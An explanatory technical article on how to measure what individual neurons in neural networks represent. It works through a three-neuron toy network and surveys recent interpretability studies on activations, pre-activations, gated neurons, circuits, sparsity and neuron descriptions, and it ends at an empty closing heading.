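# What a neuron represents: activations, pre-activations, weights and class logits as places to measure

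## What can be measured at one neuron

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output using many small arithmetic units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple fixed function to the total. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training by adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. The finished network may translate or write code very well, but nobody can look up what a particular neuron in it is for.

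Working out what a neuron represents is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers in the field examined neurons first. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, recount that early work found neurons that lined up with recognizable concepts. Researchers then noticed that many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. They called these neurons polysemantic, and much of the field moved on to features learned from groups of neurons. Interest in single neurons has recently returned. Tigges and colleagues argue that most neurons have a short, accurate description. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a similarly hopeful view by looking at what neurons contribute to the output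 as well as what activates them.

So what we conclude about a neuron depends partly on where we measure it. There are several places to measure, and a very small network is enough to show them all.

### One input through three neurons

Suppose a network sorts pairs of numbers into two classes, A and B. It has three neurons, with these values fixed by training:

| Neuron | Input weights | Bias | Output vector (toward A, toward B) |
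|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | (−1, 1) |

Given the input x = (1, 2), each neuron first computes its *pre-activation*, z = w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. For neuron 1 that is 1×1 + (−1)×2 + 0 = −1. For neuron 2 it is 1.5, and for neuron 3 it is −1 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The neuron then applies an *activation function*. The simplest common one is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the *post-activation*, or just the activation, and later layers receive only this value from the neuron. Here the three activations are 0, 1.5 and 0.5, so neuron 1 is off, or silent, and the other two are on, or firing. The list of these states (off, on, on) is the *activation pattern* for this input.

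Without the activation function, the extra layer would be pointless. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. If ReLU is removed from the little network, the score for A becomes 3.5x₁ − 2.5x₂ + 0.5, which needs no hidden neurons.

The network then multiplies each neuron's *output vector* by its activation and adds the results. Neuron 1 contributes nothing, neuron 2 contributes (1.5, 0), and neuron 3 contributes (−0.5, 0.5). The totals, 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, are the raw class scores, or *logits*.

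*Softmax* turns logits into probabilities: raise e to the power of each logit, then divide each result by their sum. For class A this gives

P(A) = e^1.0 / (e^1.0 + e^0.5) = 2.718 / (2.718 + 1.649) = 0.622.

Only the gap between the two logits matters to this figure, since adding the same number to both would leave the probabilities unchanged.

A second input, x′ = (1, 1.1), makes a useful comparison.

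| Quantity | x = (1, 2) | x′ = (1, 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations (neurons 1, 2, 3) | −1, 1.5, 0.5 | −0.1, 1.05, −0.4 |
| Activations (neurons 1, 2, 3) | 0, 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 1.05, 0 |
| Logits (A, B) | 1.0, 0.5 | 1.05, 0 |
| Probability of A | 0.622 | 0.741 |

Neuron 1's activation is 0 on both inputs, so recording activations shows no change. Its pre-activation, however, rises from −1 to −0.1. On the second input the neuron is just below its threshold, and lowering x₂ from 1.1 to 0.9 would switch it on. Later layers don't receive this information, because ReLU maps both pre-activations to 0.

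The logit for one class isn't enough to explain a change in that class's probability. Logit A barely moved, from 1.0 to 1.05, yet the probability of A rose by 12 percentage points. Nearly all of that rise came from a drop in logit B, which lost the 0.5 that neuron 3 had been contributing when neuron 3's activation fell to zero.

### Gradients and ablation

Two further tools measure influence. A *gradient* is the rate at which one quantity changes in response to a tiny change in another. The gradient of logit A with respect to neuron 3's activation is −1, the first entry of neuron 3's output vector. Training uses gradients to determine which way to adjust each weight to reduce the network's error. ReLU is flat below zero, so a silent neuron passes no gradient back to its input weights. Neuron 1 is silent on both x and x′, so its input weights would get no gradient from either.

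A neuron is usually called *dead* if it stays inactive on all the data an analyst checks. Neuron 1 is not dead in this sense, because the input (2, 1) gives it a pre-activation of 1 and it fires.

*Ablation* is a more direct method, in which the analyst replaces a neuron's activation with zero, or with its average over some data, and measures how the network's output changes. On x, zeroing neuron 2 lowers the probability of A from 0.622 to 0.269, which flips the prediction to B. Zeroing neuron 3 instead raises the probability of A to 0.818. Zeroing neuron 1 changes nothing because its activation is already zero.

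The measure of how much neuron 3 matters on x depends on what replaces its value of 0.5. Replacing it with 0 raises the probability of A to 0.818, while replacing it with 0.25, its average over the two inputs, raises the probability only to 0.731. Both results are legitimate, but the first compares the neuron's value on x with inactivity and the second with its typical value.

Running the network again for every neuron gets expensive. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, therefore estimate the effect of removing a neuron as its activation times the gradient, ignoring the sign. For neuron 3 on x that is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, exactly the amount by which logit A rises when the neuron goes to zero. The match is exact because nothing nonlinear comes after the neurons in this network. In a deeper one the estimate can be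 off. (The same paper uses "dead" for any neuron at zero on a single input, a looser sense than the one above.)

Analysts can also ablate many activations at once. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of a large language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Such ablations are one way to study *activation sparsity*, the share of neurons whose activations are zero or could be set to zero without much harm.

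### Where the neurons sit in a language model

Most of today's language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long vector of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream*. It starts as a code for the token, and every layer reads from it and adds a result to it. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately, and they contain the neurons.

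An MLP neuron works like the toy neurons, but its input weights and output vector are each as long as the residual stream. The neuron adds "its activation times one fixed vector" to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). After the last layer, another weight matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream into logits, one for each possible next token.

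In the three-neuron toy network, no layers come between a neuron's output vector and the class scores. In a transformer, this is true only of the last MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying that layer's output weights by the unembedding gives each neuron's effect on the logits as a linear function, if layer normalization (a rescaling step) is ignored. A neuron in an earlier layer also affects the logits through every later layer that uses its output, so its output vector alone doesn't determine its full effect.

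Elhage and colleagues give an architectural reason to look at individual neurons rather than individual coordinates of the residual stream they write to. One could rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning. The same isn't true of neurons, because the activation function acts on each one separately and a rotation would mix them beforehand. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that neurons form a privileged basis. This gives features some reason to line up with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will, and their paper reports limited success in finding neurons that make sense.

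### Smooth functions

Most large language models have given up plain ReLU for something smoother. The two common replacements are easy to compare in the form that *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) uses, where every function is z times a factor between 0 and 1:

- ReLU(z) = z × (0 if z is negative, 1 if it is positive)
- GELU(z) = z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls at or below z
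- SiLU(z) = z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the S-shaped sigmoid function

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU as the average output of a random switch that keeps z with probability Φ(z) and otherwise replaces it with zero. SiLU is also called Swish. The values below come from the formulas.

| z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.000001 | −0.033 |
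| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.346 | 0.311 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.400 | 1.226 |

All three functions nearly agree far from zero but differ just below it. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, note that SiLU reaches a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28 and rises back toward zero as z decreases further. An activation of −0.048 could therefore come from a pre-activation of −0.1 or about −4.55. SiLU loses less information than ReLU, which maps both to 0, but the activation alone still doesn't determine the pre-activation.

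Those small negative values can matter. If SiLU replaces ReLU in the three-neuron network and the weights stay the same, neuron 1's activation on x is −0.269 instead of 0. Its output vector is large, so this lowers A's logit by 0.54 and raises B's by 0.27. The probability of A falls to 0.449, and the network picks B. With neuron 1 ablated, it would pick A, at 0.647. This example is contrived, since a network trained with SiLU would have ended up with different weights. But Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, find that real language models use this negative region, for grammar among other things.

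### Gated neurons

Many current models go a step further and give each neuron two sets of input weights. One produces a gate value, g = w_gate·x, and the other an "in" value, u = w_in·x. The activation is their product after the gate has gone through a smooth function:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

This is SwiGLU; the version with GELU in place of SiLU is GEGLU. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) introduced both to transformers. A gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count and computation the same. The gated models still predicted missing text better, with a held-out error (log-perplexity) of 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GEGLU, against 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen later adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open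 Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

For anyone trying to read a neuron, gating makes life harder. "The pre-activation" is now two numbers, and each can have either sign. With g at 1 or −1 and u at 2 or −2, the four cases are:

| Gate value g | In value u | SiLU(g) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.731 | 1.46 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.731 | −1.46 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.269 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.269 | 0.54 |

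A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector or add nothing, while a gated neuron can also subtract the vector, and strongly. A gated neuron's positive activation can also arise in two ways. For example, 0.54 could mean that the gate and in values were both negative, or that the gate value was 1 and the in value about 0.74. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting such neurons, separates the four sign combinations because a neuron may behave quite differently in each.

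### Stored weights and recorded values

Input weights, biases and output vectors stay the same once training ends, so anyone with the model file can read them without running the model. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classified the neurons of 12 language models by comparing the directions of each neuron's three weight vectors.

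Pre-activations, activations, logits and probabilities exist only when the model is given an input. General findings about them therefore require running the model over a chosen dataset, and they hold for that dataset. For GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B over 45,734 texts totaling just over 20 million tokens. For every neuron, they counted how often each sign combination occurred. Within each combination, they recorded the average and the 16 most extreme values of g, SiLU(g), u and the final activation. The run took about five days on one A100 processor.

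Weights take less compute to examine than activations, but they don't show which inputs the neuron receives. For example, one neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has an output vector that points toward the token "again", while its gate and in weights both point roughly the opposite way. Because the two sets of input weights are so similar, Gerstner and Schütze predicted that the gate and in values would usually have the same sign, making the activation positive. Instead, the gate value was positive and the in value negative in 67.7% of cases, so the neuron mostly subtracts "again".

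These measurements give several correct descriptions of neuron 1 in the toy network, and it is unclear which, if any, captures "what the neuron represents". Its activations on x and x′ are both zero, and ablating it changes neither prediction. But its pre-activation moves nine-tenths of the way to the threshold when the input changes from one to the other. Judging by its weights, it is a detector for "x₁ is larger than x₂" that would favor A over B more strongly, per unit of activation, than either of its neighbors.

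Researchers tend to choose what to measure based on what they want to know. Gerstner and Schütze believe the most common approach is to collect the texts that activate a neuron most and look for a common theme. Others start from the output vector. Tigges and colleagues prioritize a neuron's computational role, meaning what drives it and what later neurons do with its output, over how similar the activating texts are. They argue that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic may depend on what one accepts as a single concept, and that inputs that look unrelated can serve the same computation.

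## Post-activations: sparsity and the inputs that make a neuron fire

The main argument for recording activations is that later layers receive only the activation from a neuron. The weighted sum is therefore not needed to explain what the network does after that neuron's layer.

Another argument for measuring post-activations is that neurons form a privileged basis, so a single activation might mean something on its own. Multiplying by the output weights removes this advantage, because the coordinates of an MLP layer's output are as arbitrary as any others in the residual stream. An analyst could therefore get very different results from the activations and the layer's output, even though only one matrix multiplication separates them.

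### A circuit of about 200 neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Earlier studies comparing a model's own units with learned features had used MLP outputs as the baseline. Arora and colleagues used the activations, which come one step before those outputs.

They were looking for *circuits*, small sets of internal units that together account for one behavior of a model. The candidate units included MLP activations, MLP outputs and the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's values as a longer list of features, most of which are zero on any given token.

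The behavior was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each example paired the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", with a version in which the subject changed number, "The parent". The model should continue the first with "are" and the second with "is". Some templates included a distracting noun. After "The athlete that the managers like", the right verb is "does", although the plural "managers" is closer. Each of the four templates had 300 pairs for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it. The score was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

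To choose the units, Arora and colleagues first used a method called integrated gradients. It moves one unit's activation in ten steps from its value on the altered sentence to its value on the original and averages the gradient of the logit gap along the way. Multiplying that average by the total change in activation gives an estimate of how much the unit contributed. The units with the highest estimates form the circuit. (A neuron counts separately at each token position.)

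The test is an ablation of everything else. Arora and colleagues set every unit outside the circuit to its average over a dataset and checked how much of the logit gap survived:

faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit intact − gap with everything ablated) / (gap in the full model − gap with everything ablated)

*Completeness* is the same fraction measured with the circuit ablated and the rest of the network intact. Despite the name, the ideal value is 0. Suppose the gap is 5 in the full model and 1 with everything ablated. A circuit that produces a gap of 4.6 by itself has a faithfulness of 3.6/4 = 0.9. If the gap falls to 1.2 when only the circuit is ablated, completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. The second test is useful because a circuit can reproduce a behavior and still miss a backup route through the network, which would keep the gap large after the circuit was ablated.

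Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. SAE features still did somewhat better than neurons, but that difference came from the attribution method. Arora and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats the network as linear around a given input. For instance, SiLU(z) is z × σ(z), and RelP holds σ(z) at its value on that input. It does the same with attention weights and the scaling factor in layer normalization. Where two quantities multiply, as in a gated neuron, it halves the gradient through each so that the product isn't credited twice. RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten. It uses the linear version only to score the units, and the ablation tests still run on the real model.

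With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and SAEs no longer had an advantage. Activations also performed better than the alternatives when Arora and colleagues withheld the altered sentences and measured each neuron's contribution relative to zero.

The size difference is a solid result, but Arora and colleagues' explanation, that activations are a privileged basis and outputs are not, is a hypothesis. The figure of 200 neurons is also specific to a narrow task, choosing between two verb forms in sentences built from templates. If the averages that replace the ablated neurons come from similar sentences, they preserve much of what those sentences have in common, so the circuit has to supply only what varies.

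A less formulaic test used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Tracing the Dallas question in the chat version of the model gave 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. They multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

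This is good evidence that some individual neurons have a readable causal role. It is weaker evidence about the 234 neurons outside the 23. Arora and colleagues list as a limitation that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### How many activations a model can lose

Activation sparsity is a broader measure than circuit size because it covers everything the model does with a token. With ReLU, it is easy to define as the fraction of neurons whose activation is zero. In the three-neuron network, one neuron is zero on x and two are zero on x′. Removing a neuron that is zero on an input doesn't change the output for that input, so deciding which neurons count as inactive requires no judgment.

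Smooth activation functions almost never output exactly zero, so analysts rank the activations by size, set the smallest to zero and measure how much worse the model gets. The percentage they can set to zero depends on how much worse they let the model get, whether they rank within each layer or across the whole model, and which neurons they include in the total.

These choices affect the best-known recent figure. Tigges and colleagues found that removing 92.2% of the neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B can raise its loss (prediction error) by 2.9%. In this mixture-of-experts model, the MLP layers divide their neurons into groups called experts. A small component called a router selects a few experts for each token, and one further expert, the shared expert, is always on. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a follow-up study by inneratom-ai (2026), describes the procedure. The selected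 experts in each layer together have 4,096 neurons, and Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations on each token. They did not remove any activations from the shared expert.

The 7.8% covers only the experts that the router selects. If the shared expert is included, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, which fits a shared expert of roughly 500 neurons, since (320 + 500) / (4,096 + 500) is 17.8%. inneratom-ai found that ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share to 12% while staying within the same 2.9%.

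Average loss can also hide damage to a particular skill. Tigges and colleagues study restoring reasoning with *double-negative* activations, the positive values that a gated neuron produces when its gate and in values are both negative. Keeping only the strongest activations would probably discard many of these, because SiLU turns any negative gate value into a small number.

To see how sparsity changes with scale, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that all their neurons run on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, the study measured how many neurons had to be kept to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

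In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token still rose about twentyfold.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
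| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Whether larger models are "sparser" depends on whether one looks at the share of neurons or the number. The share matters for speeding up a model by skipping neurons. The number matters more for understanding what a model did with one token, and 286,000 neurons is far more than anyone could read through. The gap between this figure and the 200 neurons in the agreement circuit is less surprising given that Arora and colleagues had to preserve only one choice between two words, while inneratom-ai had to preserve the model's predictions in general.

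The comparison across sizes is also weakened because larger models usually have a lower loss to begin with, so 2.9% of it is a smaller absolute amount. A loss of 3.0 gives a budget of 0.087, while a loss of 2.0 gives 0.058. Part of the growth in the number of neurons could therefore come from a stricter test. This seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase, but a fixed absolute budget would be a useful check.

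Neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective only when each is measured on the tokens that the router sends to it. Each neuron's strongest activations then fall on only a few distinct tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a clustering algorithm, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. The result may not carry over to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the group hasn't run this check and the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

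### Describing a neuron from its strongest examples

To learn what the inputs on which a neuron matters have in common, researchers usually run the model over a large collection of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and select the passages where the activation was highest. A person or a language model then reads the passages and writes a short description of their common theme.

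*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives a clear example from a small model trained on simple stories. One neuron's highest pre-activations fall on verbs of speech such as "announced", "whispered" and "said", and its lowest fall mostly on "is" and "are". Its pre-activations average −2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The speech verbs reach 3.5 to 3.9, about five standard deviations above the average, and the lowest values lie between −7.2 and −6.4. GELU leaves a pre-activation of 3.5 almost unchanged but turns one of −7 into practically zero. Someone looking only at activations would therefore find the speech verbs but miss that "is" and "are" produce strongly negative pre-activations.

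A plausible description may still be wrong, so researchers test it on text that the describer hasn't seen. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested descriptions of 100 random neurons from a transformer trained under a rule that lets only the strongest activations through. The language model GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the contexts that activated it most, then used only that description to sort 20 new examples into ten where the neuron was active and ten where it was silent. It scored 0.866, compared with 0.667 for neurons in a dense model of the same width. Guessing would get about half the examples right. Enforced sparsity evidently makes neurons easier to describe. However, the active examples were sampled in proportion to activation strength, so the test gives less weight to weak firings.

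Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in several ways. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. A harder test would replace the random text with passages on a related subject that don't make the neuron fire.

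In their more demanding simulation test, a model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. Ablating a neuron damages the larger model's predictions, and the test measures how much of that damage is undone by substituting the simulated values. On passages where the neuron fires strongly, the simulations recovered 73% of what could be restored. The descriptions were also good enough to guide the writing of new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to explain if the descriptions had only captured a coincidence in the top examples.

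All of these results depend on the input text. Shone and Dunlap say researchers gave up on neurons partly because automated explanations often fitted poorly and changed with the dataset. Replying to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that ordinary text is the least interesting place to look, because interpretability is meant to anticipate behavior in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes trying gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, system prompts, and prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that the descriptions would fail on these inputs. But a top-example description can include only what was in the corpus, so a neuron that fires on something rare and important could easily get a label that leaves it out.

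### The rest of the range

Even on a fixed dataset, the top examples cover only a tiny fraction of a neuron's activity. If its activation function is smooth, a neuron that fires strongly on one token in a thousand usually has nonzero activations on the other 999 too. A description based only on the top examples leaves those activations out.

A neuron's description tends to fit less well at weaker activations. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), neurons are polysemantic over broad ranges of activation, but their top activations can be as consistent in meaning as the features of a transcoder, a separately trained and sparser replacement for an MLP layer. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata gives the example of a Titanic neuron that responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata thinks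 weak activations mostly add related subjects like these. Others disagree about how many neurons are truly polysemantic, but Cammarata accepts that the share of neurons with a single meaning depends heavily on how weak an activation one still counts.

There is no standard threshold for counting a neuron as firing. An analyst can use a percentile, such as the top 3% of a neuron's activations, or a fraction of its maximum, such as everything above half. For a neuron that is nearly always inactive, the top 3% may include many values close to zero, while the half-maximum threshold may leave only a handful of tokens. Cammarata is wary of applying one rule to all neurons and would rather take each one's natural range into account.

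Other researchers try to describe the whole range of a neuron's activations by dividing it up. In 2023, La Rosa and colleagues introduced an early method for vision models called clustered compositional explanations. It uses k-means to split a neuron's activations into a fixed number of clusters, each covering a band of activation. Each cluster gets its own explanation, which is a logical combination of concepts such as "water or river".

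Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, object that such methods rely on clustering heuristics and do not model how the activations are distributed. Their own method, NeuronLens, begins with text that already has labels, for example news stories marked as World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. For each unit and each label, they found that the values roughly follow a bell curve, often with a different center for each label. They therefore assign to each concept the range

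[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

where μ is the average value on texts with that label and σ is the standard deviation. On an exact bell curve this covers nearly 99% of the values. If a unit has an average of 2 on Business stories with a standard deviation of 0.4, its Business range runs from 1 to 3.

The topics of the texts seem to vary across a range. For unit 1525 in Llama-3.2-3B, stories near the average are about microchips and processors. Stories near the upper boundary are about the business side of technology, such as Wi-Fi subscription plans, and one near the lower boundary is about a gene that turned mice into marathon runners. An analyst who read only the top examples could easily think this unit was about telecom companies.

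To test whether the ranges matter causally, Haider and colleagues tried to erase one category at a time from a model's classifications. A good intervention sharply reduces accuracy on the target category without affecting the others. They selected the units with the highest activations for that category (30% of the units in Llama and 50% in GPT-2) and compared two interventions. One set the selected units to zero on every input, and the other set a unit to zero only when its value fell in the target category's range.

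| Model and dataset | Target accuracy lost, whole unit | Target accuracy lost, range only | Other categories, whole unit | Other categories, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 points | 84.9 points | 15.5 points | 6.3 points |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

The range method damages the target nearly as much as zeroing whole units does, and damages everything else clearly less. It also harms the model's general abilities less. Llama's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is normally 7.0. It rose to 12.8 when Haider and colleagues zeroed whole units for AG-News, but only to 8.0 when they zeroed the ranges.

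Some of this follows from the design, because the range contains nearly all the values that a unit takes on the target category. Zeroing the range is therefore almost the same as zeroing the unit whenever the input is a target text. The damage to other categories is the informative result, and in Llama it remains severe. A range is five standard deviations wide, so if two categories have equally wide curves, their ranges overlap unless their averages are at least five standard deviations apart. The Llama results suggest that few categories have averages that far apart.

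A more basic difficulty is that the units in this study are coordinates of the hidden state that each layer produces, not neurons in the sense used here. Haider and colleagues intervene on these coordinates in the second-to-last layer. No activation function acts on these coordinates individually, and a value near zero doesn't mean that a coordinate is off, so there is little reason to expect their strongest values to be special. NeuronLens shows that analysts can do better than treating a coordinate as all or nothing, but it can't show whether the middle of an MLP neuron's range matters.

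For MLP neurons, the usual defense of top examples is that strong activations account for most of a neuron's effect. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence on later computation when their activations are above the 97th percentile or, on the negative side, below the 3rd. They also report that descriptions predict stronger firings more precisely. If so, the gaps in top-example descriptions are fairly harmless, because the descriptions cover the part of the range that most affects later computation.

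Two other findings are consistent with this. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* keeps only the top 50 or so activations and compares the result with a transcoder. The neurons reproduce the layer's output less accurately than the transcoder does, but they preserve the model's final predictions better. Much of what the weaker activations add to the layer's output evidently makes little difference to the next token. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post, first finds the neurons with the most causal influence and then looks at their activations. These activations have sharper peaks than average, with a mean peak about 93% higher, and are easier to compare across prompts.

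The defense is weaker where the network is less sparse. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, inneratom-ai had to keep 37.9% of the neurons on each token. The average neuron was therefore kept on more than a third of tokens, so a description based on the top 3% of its activations would leave out most of the tokens where the model needed it.

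## Pre-activations in ReLU networks: how far a silent neuron is from firing

A silent ReLU neuron's activation is always zero, but its pre-activation varies from input to input, so an analyst can ask how close the neuron came to firing on each one.

### Distance to the threshold

A neuron with two inputs switches on or off along a line, where its pre-activation is zero. With more inputs, the line becomes a plane or a hyperplane. The shortest distance from an input to this threshold is

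distance = |z| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the input weight vector. For neuron 1 in the three-neuron network, ‖w‖ = √(1² + (−1)²) = 1.41. Its pre-activation is −1 on x = (1, 2) and −0.1 on x′ = (1, 1.1), so it is 0.71 from its threshold on x and 0.07 on x′. The shortest route from x runs in the direction of w and reaches the threshold at (1.5, 1.5).

Raw pre-activations aren't comparable between neurons because their scale is partly arbitrary. Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024), in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, describe a well-known symmetry of these networks. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. With a factor of ten, neuron 1's pre-activation on x goes from −1 to −10, but the distance from x to the neuron's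 firing boundary stays at 0.71 because ‖w‖ also grows tenfold.

The formula measures distance in the space of the layer's own inputs, which in a deeper layer are the activations of earlier neurons. To measure how much the original image would have to change, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, replace w with the gradient of z with respect to the network's input. The result can be wrong for an individual deep neuron, because the gradient can change if the path to its threshold crosses another neuron's threshold first. The smallest distance among all the neurons is exact, because no neuron switches on or off before that point. In the toy network, neuron 3 has the smallest distance on x. It is on and 0.35 away from switching off.

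In trained networks the smallest distance is often tiny. Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary four-layer network to recognize handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. For half of the 10,000 test images, the smallest distance to a neuron's threshold was at most 0.0006. They trained a second network with a penalty on steep gradients and on pre-activations between −1 and 1. Its median distance was 0.0092 at the same accuracy, so the task doesn't require neurons to be so close to switching.

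*Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) describes an earlier result that the average distance to the nearest threshold shrinks in proportion to the number of neurons. In a large network, some neuron is nearly always close to switching, so finding one is not informative by itself. It is more useful to know which neuron is close and how much its switching would affect the output.

### Finding an input that makes a neuron fire

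An analyst can generate an input that excites a neuron instead of searching a dataset for one. Feature visualization starts from an image, such as random noise, computes the gradient of the neuron's value with respect to the pixels, changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats. *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, lists single neurons, whole channels and class scores among the possible targets.

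If the neuron is silent on the starting image, its activation has zero gradient, so gradient ascent on the activation never changes the image. Its pre-activation still has a gradient, which for a first-layer neuron is w. If the search starts at x and adds 0.1 × w at each step, each step raises neuron 1's pre-activation by 0.1 × ‖w‖² = 0.2. The neuron reaches its threshold after five steps and fires on the sixth.

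The simplest remedy is therefore to optimize the pre-activation. In Lucid, a visualization library for TensorFlow, an analyst can do this by choosing a layer such as "mixed4b_pre_relu" in the image network InceptionV1. Optimizing the pre-activation doesn't fully solve the problem for deep neurons, because the gradient must also pass back through earlier ReLUs, and the silent ones block it.

Lucid can also override the ReLU gradient. The PyTorch library visual, which reimplements the method, leaves the forward pass unchanged and computes the normal gradient first. If that gradient is zero throughout a layer for a given image, the library substitutes one that also passes through silent neurons, but only where following it would raise their pre-activations. After the first 16 steps, it returns to the normal gradient.

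*Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (2024) uses two copies of a network with the same weights. The original computes the activations, and the other computes the gradients with leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of replacing them with zero. In the image network ResNet18, this produced images that activated their target classes more strongly and seemed clearer. The targets were classes rather than silent hidden neurons, which suggests that blocked gradients in the layers between the image and the class outputs had limited the search. The leaky gradients are not the network's true gradients, but an analyst can check the finished image by running it through the original network.

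Researchers can also search for images that inhibit a neuron. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) notes that nearly every interpretability method relies on images that excite a unit, and raises the question of how a network might build a banana detector that doesn't respond to duckbills. Minimizing a ReLU neuron's activation helps little with such questions, because the activation can't fall below zero. Minimizing the pre-activation, which can be negative, can find the patterns that most strongly inhibit firing.

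### What sparsity leaves undetermined

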